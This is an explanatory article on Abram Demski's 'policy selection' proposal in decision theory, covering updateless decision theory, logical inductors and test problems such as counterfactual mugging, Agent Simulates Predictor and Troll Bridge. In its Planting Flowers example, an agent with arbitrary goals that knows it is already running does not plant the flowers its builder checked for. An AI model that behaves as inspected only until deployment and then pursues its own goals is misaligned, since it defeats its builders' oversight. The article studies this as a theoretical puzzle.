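# Policy selection under logical uncertainty: Abram Demski's proposal and the dispute over when to commit

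## Why an agent might choose its policy before it knows more

Policy selection is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Abram Demski proposed it in a December 2017 post, "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems". The agent thinks for a short while and then picks a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe or work out. From then on, the policy determines how the agent uses whatever it learns.

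The idea grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that Wei Dai began to publish in 2009. An updateless agent does what looked best before some piece of information arrived, even after it has arrived. Dai's theories suit an agent with unlimited time to compute, and Demski wanted something for agents whose time is limited. People still disagree about when such an agent should stop thinking and choose, and about what happens when several agents all try to choose first.

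### A payment that looks good only in advance

The standard example used to argue for choosing early is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On tails, Omega gives you $1,000 if it predicts you would have paid on heads. You know all this, and the game happens only once.

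Before the toss, an agent that will pay expects to lose $100 on heads and gain $1,000 on tails, for an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450. An agent that will refuse gets nothing either way, so an agent that can bind itself in advance to pay should do so. Once the coin shows heads, paying is a pure loss of $100. The agent's goals haven't changed, but it no longer gives any weight to the tails branch because it knows that branch didn't happen.

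The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what it is evidence for. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains, using smaller stakes, that agents following either theory refuse to pay at this point, while a UDT agent pays. Beforehand, however, the CDT and EDT agents would gladly replace their theory with one that pays. They therefore lack reflective consistency here, which is the property of not wanting to replace one's own way of deciding.

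Blackmail is a less fanciful example of the same point. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an automated stock trader and a researcher who can predict what it will do. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, the trader loses less money by paying. But the researcher releases it only after predicting that the trader will reason this way, so a trader whose policy is to refuse avoids the blackmail.

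Soares and Fallenstein argue from this that, in general, an agent gives up nothing by choosing a policy, because it can always pick the policy of responding to each observation in the ordinary way, whereas an agent that starts from the observation can't always reproduce the best policy. That seems right, but "best" here means best by the prior, the beliefs the agent held at the start. Someone who has just seen heads can fairly ask why those beliefs should still determine the choice. If the prior was foolish, the agent is stuck with a foolish policy, and most of the later problems come from this dependence on the prior.

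In Newcomb's problem, which goes back to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick, a predictor forecasts your choice before you make it. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds a million dollars if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both always brings $1,000 more, yet the people who take one box leave rich. A CDT agent takes both, but would want to change its theory if it knew in advance that it would face the problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a harsher version with transparent boxes. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, you would still leave the $1,000 behind even though you can see the million. The predictor needn't be perfect in any of these cases. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who forecast their own system's behaviour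 with 90% accuracy.

### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. On seeing an observation o, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

E(u | on seeing o, I do a),

where u is the agent's utility and the expectation E comes from the prior, not from what the agent believes after seeing o. In counterfactual mugging, o is "heads, and Omega asks for $100". By the prior, paying on that observation is worth $450 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. It needs no promise or contract to get there.

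Dai had assumed that choosing each action this way would produce a good overall strategy, because the theory accounts for the logical links between instances of the same agent. *UDT1.01* quotes a passage describing this assumption and the discovery of an apparent counterexample. In a simple counterexample from Demski and colleagues, you ask an agent to press a red or green button, wipe its memory of the choice, tell it this is the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each.

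Pressing green twice is best, but a UDT 1.0 agent on its second try may still press red. Suppose it assigns probability q to its other choice being red. If pressing either button gives it no evidence about that other choice, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is worth more whenever q is above two thirds, so an agent whose prior happens to expect red from itself will press red, which makes that expectation correct. The words "second time" matter because they make the two situations different observations. If the two rounds looked identical to the agent, a single choice would apply to both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

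UDT 1.1 fixes the fault by scoring whole policies. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of E(u | my policy is π), again using the prior, and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it receives. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, explains that the agent scores every mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, keeps the best one, and afterwards only has to look up the answer. In the button example, green-green scores highest of the four policies.

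With two actions and thirty possible observations, an agent already has more than a billion policies to choose from, and Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles everything in one big computation. UDT 2 partly addresses this problem. As Demski (2019) describes it in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, UDT 2 treats policies as programs instead of lookup tables, and the agent decides as it goes how long to search for the best one. A program can include an instruction to think more before acting, so the agent can choose a policy early without committing to a particular action.

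### When the coin is a digit of pi

So far the agent has been uncertain about a coin toss, whose result it can't work out by thinking. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100; if it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit is in much the same position as an agent before the coin toss. But the digit already follows from things the agent knows, and the agent is uncertain only because it hasn't done the arithmetic. This is called logical uncertainty.

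*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* turns the puzzle into a bet. Suppose an AI can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi, and has to write a program that will face Omega on its behalf with all the computing power it needs. The AI must decide only whether the program pays when asked. If the program pays, the AI has in effect accepted a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. When both are equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so any agent willing to bet on digits of pi should accept it. But it seems that, to be consistent, the agent must go on paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

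A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that the question makes sense. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must then ask what you would have done if it had been even and you had checked. But if you had checked, you would have found it odd, so there is no such situation to ask about. The objection has force against an agent that checks the digit before answering, but it seems weaker against the program, whose author fixed the answer in advance, because Omega only has to read what the program does when asked for money.

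If the bet represents the problem fairly, thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that computes the digit moves from a probability of one half to certainty and stops giving weight to the other outcome, just as it did when it saw heads. An agent that is updateless about everything would therefore have to choose its policy before computing anything, which is impossible because finding a good policy takes computation. The agent also has ordinary reasons to compute the digit, since the facts it works out are useful in many other situations.

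Dai's formulas treat the expectation E as already computed. This causes no problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, because its prior already contains every digit of pi, leaving no uncertainty about the digit to be updateless about. A real agent has to stop computing at some point, and UDT 1.0 and 1.1 don't specify how much arithmetic belongs to the prior and how much counts as new information. UDT 2 lets the agent decide how long to think, but Demski wrote in 2019 that this doesn't really solve the problem in a nice way.

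### Probabilities as prices

An exact account of an agent that stops reasoning early needs a theory of what the agent believes when it stops. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory therefore can't describe an agent that is unsure of the digit because it hasn't computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to allow this kind of uncertainty, and Demski's proposal builds on it.

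Their model is a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence after n steps of thought, and P_n is the full list of prices that day. A slow prover publishes a few more theorems each day, and traders buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, counting every valuation of its shares that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is proved, every share bought earns 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit, while its possible loss never exceeds what it spent before the proof.

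A logical inductor is a market that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable inductor exists for any such prover, and gave an algorithm. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve desirable properties of a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed inductors to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

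For any sequence of theorems that are quick to write down, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. The inductor therefore gets ahead of the prover, by a margin that can grow without limit. If no efficient method predicts the far digits of pi, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to such a digit being a 7 and, by the same theorem, about one half to its being even, which is the right way to treat the logical coin.

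All of this holds in the limit, but policy selection depends on early beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so every price could be zero on day 23. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its final value. Only provable sentences have a final price of $1, so one could decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price after the named day is more than the margin below $1. No program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can name these days in general.

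Demski and colleagues warn that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". This is a problem for UDT 2 in particular, because the agent has to judge early on whether to commit or keep thinking. Demski observes that its early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are for it to make that judgment. The definition of an inductor does not guarantee this.

### Two obstacles to deciding with an inductor

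Better beliefs would not be enough either, because an inductor only assigns probabilities, and the agent still needs a way to turn them into decisions. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant (2017) showed how the obvious method, taking the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities, goes wrong.

One obstacle is that nobody observes what an untaken action would have brought. Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10 and its payoff equals what it takes. It should take the 10, but a valid logical inductor can lead it to take the 5. This can happen if one trader holds most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which lapse if their condition fails. The trader correctly bets that the payoff will be 5 if the agent takes the 5, and bets that it will be far below 5 if the agent takes the 10. The trader's wealth lets it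 set the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The bets about the 10 then lapse, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

The seriousness of this problem is debatable. Commenters on Garrabrant's post noted that agents reasoning from formal proofs with stronger resources avoid the trap, and that an inductor with extra logical consistency would get the 5-and-10 case right. But that case represents harder ones in which the agent can't find such a proof. The rich trader is also a worst case, which researchers use because the dynamics of inductors are so hard to analyse.

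The usual remedy is for the agent to explore, picking a random action with some small probability so that it collects evidence about every action. This works in the 5-and-10 case, where the agent comes to take the 10 nearly always, but it is dangerous when one bad action could be disastrous. Garrabrant's deeper objection is that acting at random and acting by choice can have different consequences, especially when someone is predicting the agent. Suppose the agent is still rewarded for taking the 10, but gets a much larger reward for being *predicted* to take the 5, by a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows. The predictor can't foresee the agent's random actions, so its prediction doesn't depend on them. In the agent's experiments, taking the 10 therefore always earns more, so the agent settles on the 10 and forgoes the larger reward, much as a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem.

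The other obstacle is the lack of updatelessness about computations. Garrabrant gives the predictor far more power than the agent, enough to foresee its random moves, but hides from it one bit, a 0 or a 1, that the agent can see. The agent again earns more by taking the 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on seeing a 0. The best policy is therefore to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1. But once the agent sees a 0, it has no reason to care about the prediction, and if it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. It takes the 10 in both cases and misses the reward. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who stay vague about harmless matters so that their silence gives nothing away when they have a secret.

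A Bayesian agent, which learns by conditioning a fixed prior on what it sees, could solve this with UDT 1.1 by using the prior, under which the bit is still uncertain, to choose its policy. An inductor has no such prior. Its prices on day 1,000 are not its prices on day 10 conditioned on some theorems, because they have also changed in ways that no earlier state included as possibilities. Demski proposes using one of the inductor's earlier states to choose the policy, even though those states are crude.

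## An early, brief reasoner picks the policy: Demski's case

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) has the agent consult the same logical inductor twice. The agent first runs the inductor for a small number of steps, f(n), and uses the prices at that point to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor to step n, gives the later prices to the policy as input, and does whatever the policy outputs. f(n) has to be far smaller than n, and Demski's example is log n.

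Demski imagines an endless series of decision problems, and in problem n the agent has n steps to think. The agent cares only about its payoff in the current problem, but the inductor can learn from how earlier problems turned out. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then in problem one million the agent chooses its policy from the prices after 19 steps and acts on the prices after a million steps.

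### The construction

Writing m for f(n), the agent's preferred policy is

best_n = argmax over p in Π_n of E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p].

Π_n is the set of policies available in problem n. Each policy is a program that takes the prices P_n and returns an action. U(x) is the agent's payoff in problem x, policy(x) is the policy it uses there, and E_m is the expectation according to the prices after m steps. The argmax picks the policy p for which that expectation is highest. With a small probability the agent explores, which here means using a random member of Π_n instead of best_n. If policy_n is the policy it ends up with, its action is

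A(n) = policy_n(P_n).

An inductor assigns prices to sentences, so expected payoffs have to be calculated from those prices. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues average the prices of the sentences "it is above 0", "it is above 1/m", and so on up to (m − 1)/m. With m = 4 and prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 0.6. They avoid the more obvious method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results, because early prices may not yet reflect that the quantity has only one value. Several values could have high prices at once, which could push the total above 1.

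Conditioning on a policy needs similar care. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, and Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 1. In their example, an inductor's prices on day 17 don't yet follow the logic of "and", so "A and B" is priced at 0.12 but B at only 0.01. Without the cap, the conditional probability would be 1,200%. Demski's proposal uses a market at about this stage to choose the policy.

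The formula refers to an unspecified problem x instead of n because n can be so large that the market at step m isn't yet trading sentences that mention it, whereas m is much shorter to write down. In the example above, f(x) = 19 holds for every x from 524,288 to 1,048,575, so the early market is used only to estimate which policy does best across that range. Demski also assumes a stronger market than usual, which even traders with exponential time can't exploit. Such a market must eventually assign good probabilities to sentences whose length is a fixed multiple of the length of m. The agent should lose little by not naming n, since the policy can look up sentences about the true n in P_n before it acts.

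The set Π_n has to grow with n, or it might never include the best policy, but it must grow slowly. If new policies arrive too fast, the estimates for most of them may be badly wrong at any given time, even though each estimate improves later. Choosing the maximum then favours policies that the market overrates. For example, if a thousand policies are each worth 0.5 and the estimates miss by anything up to 0.2 in either direction, the highest estimate will be nearly 0.7.

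Demski's remedy relies on the traders. If the chosen policies are regularly overrated by some amount δ, a trader can find all the policies whose estimates are within a margin smaller than δ of the highest and bet that they are all overrated, without predicting which one the agent will pick. No trader can profit like this forever against an inductor, so the overrating must disappear, provided Π_n grows slowly enough for the trader to make these calculations in the time available at step m. Demski thinks a suitable rate very likely exists but did not work it out.

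Because a policy can be any program, the early market could choose one that ignores P_n and builds its own beliefs from scratch. The proposal would then amount to little more than letting the agent design its own successor. Demski grants this, but points out that the policies of interest in the standard problems are mostly simple and rely on P_n for the difficult reasoning. For instance, taking the action with the highest expected payoff only requires comparing a few numbers.

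### Exploring over policies

Demski had sketched the two-stage design in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, to answer Garrabrant's complaint that an agent can't learn from random actions what happens when others foresee its choice. The natural fix is to explore in a way that others can foresee, but if the agent's own inductor can foresee it too, the agent has no reliable expectations about the actions it knows it won't take.

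Choosing the policy early gets around this. The agent can base its exploration on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price at step m is below 1%. Traders would profit by buying the sentence if its price were reliably below 1%, since it would then be true, and by selling it if the price were reliably above. The price therefore stays near 1%, and the market at step m can't give exploration a more accurate probability than that. But anyone who runs the calculation for longer than m steps can see what the price was, and so whether the agent is exploring.

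The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates why the agent should experiment with whole policies. Each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that experiments by predictably cooperating invites the other player to defect, and so learns to defect itself. A policy can instead make cooperation depend on what the other player is likely to do.

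### Agent Simulates Predictor

The clearest gain comes in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which extra computing power seems to make the agent worse off. The predictor runs an inductor for g(n) steps, which is more than f(n) but fewer than n. Demski gives no sums, so this illustration uses the usual ones. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds up to $1,000,000, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent will leave the small box.

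An agent that decides at step n has time to repeat the predictor's whole calculation, so it knows exactly how much the large box holds. Whatever the amount, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the large one, so the agent takes both. The predictor doesn't have time to simulate the agent in full, but over the series of problems it learns that this agent takes both boxes. It therefore leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

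An agent that chooses its policy at step m hasn't yet worked out the prediction. Suppose it considers policies that take only the large box with probability q, and otherwise take both. The predictor runs for longer than m steps, so it can work out which policy the agent chose, and it will expect one-boxing with probability q. If it fills the large box in proportion to that expectation, the agent's expected payoff is

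$1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000 + $999,000q.

This is highest at q = 1, where the agent always takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

The predictor might instead fill the large box only if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. Any q below 0.95 then leaves that box empty and earns at most $1,000. From 0.95 upwards the agent expects $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − q), which falls as q rises, so the best q is just above 0.95 and brings almost $1,000,050. The extra $50 comes from also taking the small box about one time in twenty. A sensible agent would probably leave some margin, because the predictor becomes accurate only in the limit, and raising q from 0.95 to 0.96 costs $10 while falling below the cutoff costs about $1,000,000.

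The early market learns this from exploration. When the agent tries a policy of taking both boxes, the predictor can predict this and leaves the large box empty. The market therefore comes to expect about $1,000 from such policies and $1 million from one-boxing.

A comment under *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes the difference in terms of proofs. An agent that has thought only briefly can adopt the policy of one-boxing even if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects two-boxing. Adopting this policy makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. For an agent that has already found the proof, the prediction is a fact. The commenter adds that the agent should still think for as long as it can, and that only the decision about how to use its conclusions has to come early.

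The agent's use of an inductor matters here. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a version, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev, in which both sides reason by formal proof. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor uses stronger axioms but looks only at proofs up to a fixed length. If the large box is full, the agent can prove by simulating the predictor that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If the large box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both brings $1,000. It takes both either way, the predictor proves that it will, and the large box stays empty. When the two sides swap axioms, the agent can trust the predictor's reasoning, and it takes one box and gets the million.

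One commenter there suggested that two-boxing may be the right choice for the weaker agent, which can't be sure that the predictor's axioms are consistent. That seems a fair defence of the agent's reasoning, but the agent still gets $1,000.

Stopping the search for proofs early probably wouldn't help such an agent choose a good policy. According to the discussion under *Predictable Exploration*, the agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's conclusions are sound, and it is very unlikely that any point meets both conditions. An inductor can learn to trust a stronger system's outputs without proving that system sound, so a suitable point quite likely exists for it, though nobody in the discussion proved this.

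The same method handles Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, though Demski doesn't work through it. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the actions earn 5 or 10 points (up to a scale factor), and the large reward, available only when the bit is 1, adds another 100. Always taking the 10 earns 10 points, while taking the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 earns an average of ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5 points. The agent learns the nth bit only at step n, so at step m the two values are still equally likely and the second policy looks best. Once it has chosen that policy, it takes the 5 even after seeing a 0.

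This example also bears on Stuart Armstrong's question, under Demski's post, of whether an agent facing counterfactual mugging could simply commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that this works as a special case, but that information doesn't divide neatly into what an agent should ignore and what it should use. An agent that ignored the hidden bit could do no better than always taking the 5, which is worth 55 points. To get the other 2.5 points, it has to look at the bit and respond as it would have chosen to beforehand.

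### Other test problems

Demski's results describe what the agent does in the limit, and the arguments for them are informal. The 5-and-10 problem is the easiest case. Exploring over policies solves it just as exploring over actions does, because the rich trader's false bets about the 10 no longer always lapse.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent ends up paying Omega as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by step m. Paying still has the higher expected value at that step, so the agent chooses a policy of paying and follows it even after P_n has revealed the digit. If the market can compute the digit by step m, the agent has already updated on it when it chooses a policy, and only a slower-growing f would change the result.

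In XOR blackmail, a less familiar problem, an agent faces a small chance of a disaster. Someone who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter asking for money if either the disaster happens or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that takes the letter's arrival as given can reason that if it pays, there has been no disaster, so paying looks attractive.

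Paying is no longer attractive when the agent chooses a policy. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and its expected loss is $10,000. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, which is 99% of the time, so it loses another $990 on average without making the disaster any less likely. Demski concludes that the agent will learn to refuse. The predictor has to know how the agent would respond to a letter it may never send, so Demski has it examine a simulated copy of the agent that always receives the letter.

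Demski is much less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and calls only one outcome plausible. In that outcome, the agent settles on a policy called NicerBot, which uses P_n to estimate the probability that the other player will cooperate, and then cooperates with that probability plus a small amount, ε. Matching the other player's probability gives that player a reason to cooperate. Adding ε is meant to make two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation instead of staying at some lower level.

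Suppose cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $3. Someone who cooperates with probability r against NicerBot expects 3(r + ε) − r = 2r + 3ε dollars, which rises with r. But once r reaches 1 − ε, NicerBot cooperates for certain, and cooperating more only costs money. The best reply is therefore to be slightly less cooperative than NicerBot, so two NicerBots are not in equilibrium. Demski thought they might still hover near full cooperation.

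How well NicerBot works also depends on its opponent. *Predictable Exploration* notes that the simple inductor-based versions of EDT and CDT would defect against it. A cleverer opponent might also defect to teach the agent that it has to offer more. Demski left open how several policy-selecting agents would behave together.

### Counterfactuals from an earlier state

A decision theory needs a way to work out what would happen if the agent did something it may not in fact do. CDT and its relatives try to do this with a special account of counterfactuals, but Demski doubts that such an account can be found. Someone outside a decision problem can treat it as a function, put in different agents and compare the results. The agent can't do this because it is part of the problem. Demski complains that theorists can use the word "counterfactual" to stand for whatever would lead the agent to the conclusion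 they want, and then hope that somebody will later define it to fit.

Policy selection uses ordinary conditional expectations, as EDT does, but takes them from an early state of the inductor. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the market's conditional expectation at step m for a policy of taking both boxes is $1,000, because in its estimates the predictor responds to the policy. By step n the agent knows that the large box holds B, so taking both brings B + $1,000. In Demski's view, neither figure is the one correct answer to what would happen if the agent took both boxes. Different amounts of computation give different pictures of how the outcome depends on the agent, and some of these pictures have most of the features people want from counterfactuals.

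This means the agent doesn't need a separate theory of counterfactuals, but someone still has to decide which state to consult. Conditional expectations alone don't determine that choice, and in the example the agent gets a million dollars or a thousand depending on it.

### The comparison with UDT 2

Paul Christiano commented on Demski's post that the proposal looked very close to UDT 2, and asked whether it got any problem right that UDT 2 got wrong. Demski didn't expect so, but said that policy selection, unlike UDT 2, has a precise definition. He added that it is only mostly updateless, with f determining how much the agent works out before committing.

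In practice, policy selection and UDT 2 may be even closer, because both can choose a policy that postpones the real decision. The more important difference seems to be that policy selection is precisely defined. This makes it possible to check what the agent does in a given problem, and Demski used the definition to argue that the agent fails the Troll Bridge problem whatever f is.

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", though he judged that it solved more problems at once than any other such trick then known. It offers no principle for choosing f, and a slow-growing f delays every result that holds in the limit. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the market that chooses the policy reaches its hundredth step only when n is 2^100, or about 10^30.

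## When to choose, and what no timing can fix

The choice of f determines how ignorant the agent is when it picks its policy. Take a digit of pi that the market prices correctly after 1,000 steps. If f(n) is the square root of n, the early market prices the digit correctly from problem one million onwards, and from then on the agent refuses to pay Omega over it. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent keeps paying until n reaches 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. But at problem one million, this agent picks its policy after only 19 steps, when the market's prices may still be nonsense.

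Demski regards this as a real trade-off. To pay in muggings over easy digits, an agent has to take seriously the possibility that easy arithmetic comes out differently, and an agent that ignorant will also take much crazier possibilities seriously. Armstrong had also asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond to them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs aren't good enough for the agent to recognise a mugging.

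Sometimes the agent has the harmful knowledge from the start. In Demski's Planting Flowers problem, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it arbitrary goals. The builder reads the code carefully and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never existing would. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting reduces that by 3. A policy of planting is then worth 7, and a policy of not planting is worth 0 because the builder never runs that agent. An agent that already knows it is running compares 7 for planting with 10 for not planting, so it doesn't plant.

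The agent therefore has to choose before it knows whether it exists. It can do this if its utility function also covers worlds where the builder never runs it, and if its axioms don't rule those worlds out. But it would be natural to give an agent axioms about itself or sensory input, and it could infer its own existence from either. There may then be no step early enough for it to make the choice.

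### Rules for what to ignore

Commenting on Demski's post years later, Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't use the same trick twice. The agent would use the market at step f(f(n)) to choose how to use the market at step f(n), and use that one to choose how to use P_n. If f is the logarithm, the three markets in problem one million would run for 4 steps, 19 steps and a million steps. The idea looks best when n is so large that even the earliest market is sensible. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on designs like this, agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases. They give more protection against learning something harmful, but they also make the agent rely more on a very early market that leads to silly choices, and the designer still has to choose how fast f should grow.

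Demski would rather respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction can do harm. An AI that is updateless about too much can give up control to beings that we don't think exist, because its early beliefs gave them some weight. An AI that updates on too much can miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. People can at least form a view about which beings are worth bargaining with, while a market can't do so after 19 steps. But people's intuitions about counterfactual mugging already conflict.

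Soto thinks no general solution exists. An early market is chaotic because it has updated on too little, while an agent that updates on too much gains knowledge it should have avoided. To stop updating at the right point, the agent would have to know which information it wants. It can know this only if it has already thought for a long time, and so has updated, or if it started with a lucky prior.

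An agent does not avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If its procedure for deciding responds to the information, its behaviour still varies with what it learned, and a predictor can take advantage of that. If the procedure ignores the information, the agent is following a rule that its early beliefs had to get right. This seems to rule out a solution for every possible environment, but not a rule that works well in the environments an agent is likely to meet. Soto therefore wants people to study the human prior and our actual circumstances.

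Compromise is easier when a problem repeats. Suppose Omega repeatedly offers the same mugging over a digit of pi, asking for $100 or paying $10,000. An agent that pays only the first ten times loses $1,000 if the digit is unfavourable and gains $100,000 if it is favourable. In the discussion of a later Demski post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one participant favoured accepting such offers a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time. Another replied that in any single round the agent has to either update or not. That is true, but the agent has still limited how much it can lose through a bad prior.

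A more exact rule is to learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed when it works out what the agent would have done. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Paying is worth ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1 = $1.25 if the visible bit is 1, but ¼ × $2 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.25 if it is 0. Paying only when the visible bit is 1 is therefore worth ½ × $1.25 = $0.625, so the agent gains by looking.

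This works only if Omega leaves the visible bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden bit as 0. If Omega imagines both bits as 0, an agent that pays only on a visible 1 never receives the $2 but still pays $1 one time in eight.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the same principle with a coin of unknown bias, where Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. If every bias is equally likely and the agent sees ten practice tosses all land heads, the probability of another head is 11/12. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, a policy of paying loses about 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter what it saw.

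The rule is harder to apply to arithmetic. To imagine a different digit of pi, Omega has to decide which of the agent's calculations would change along with it. Two agents might make the same choices but compute the digit in different ways, and Omega might alter one agent's calculation and overlook the other's. Omega would then be rewarding how an agent thinks rather than what it chooses, which seems unfair.

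However, a mugging over a digit can avoid impossible arithmetic. Suppose nobody can compute the digit yet, and Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone computes it. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with the probability it estimated, and if it is odd, Omega asks for the $1. An agent that Omega can count on to pay expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, so it benefits from being updateless about the digit.

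Demski and colleagues want an agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to, such as when its choice affects other possible outcomes. They don't yet know how to achieve this for an agent with limited computing power, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defends the simple proposal of being updateless about physics but learning about logic. Such an agent pays in a counterfactual mugging that depends on an ordinary coin toss, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It forgoes the gains from muggings over digits of pi, which may be rare. But it seems to lose more than that, because it also takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor.

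The line between physics and logic is also blurred, since an agent that reads a digit off a calculator learns the result of a computation from a physical observation. Even if everyone agreed where the line was, some agents might gain by being updateless about logic too, and this matters when agents bargain.

### Troll Bridge

According to Demski, who credits the main ideas to Sam Eisenstat, no growing f solves the Troll Bridge problem. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Staying put is worth 5, crossing safely 10, and crossing while exploring 0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier puzzle with the same payoffs, but there the good outcome depends on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

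An agent that decided to cross would get 10. A pessimistic agent may never discover this, because it crosses only when exploring and gets 0 every time. Demski argues that even an optimistic agent eventually stops crossing, though it may cross safely many times first.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. If a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Here X is "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0", for some large n. As before, m is f(n).

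1. Suppose there is a proof of X by step m.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either its best policy told it to cross, or it is exploring.
3. The market has seen the proof, so it expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying. The best policy therefore tells the agent to stay.
4. So the agent must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. It follows that if X has a proof by step m, X is true.
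6. The agent can work through steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X without assuming anything.
7. The market now expects 0 from crossing, and the agent stays put except when it explores.

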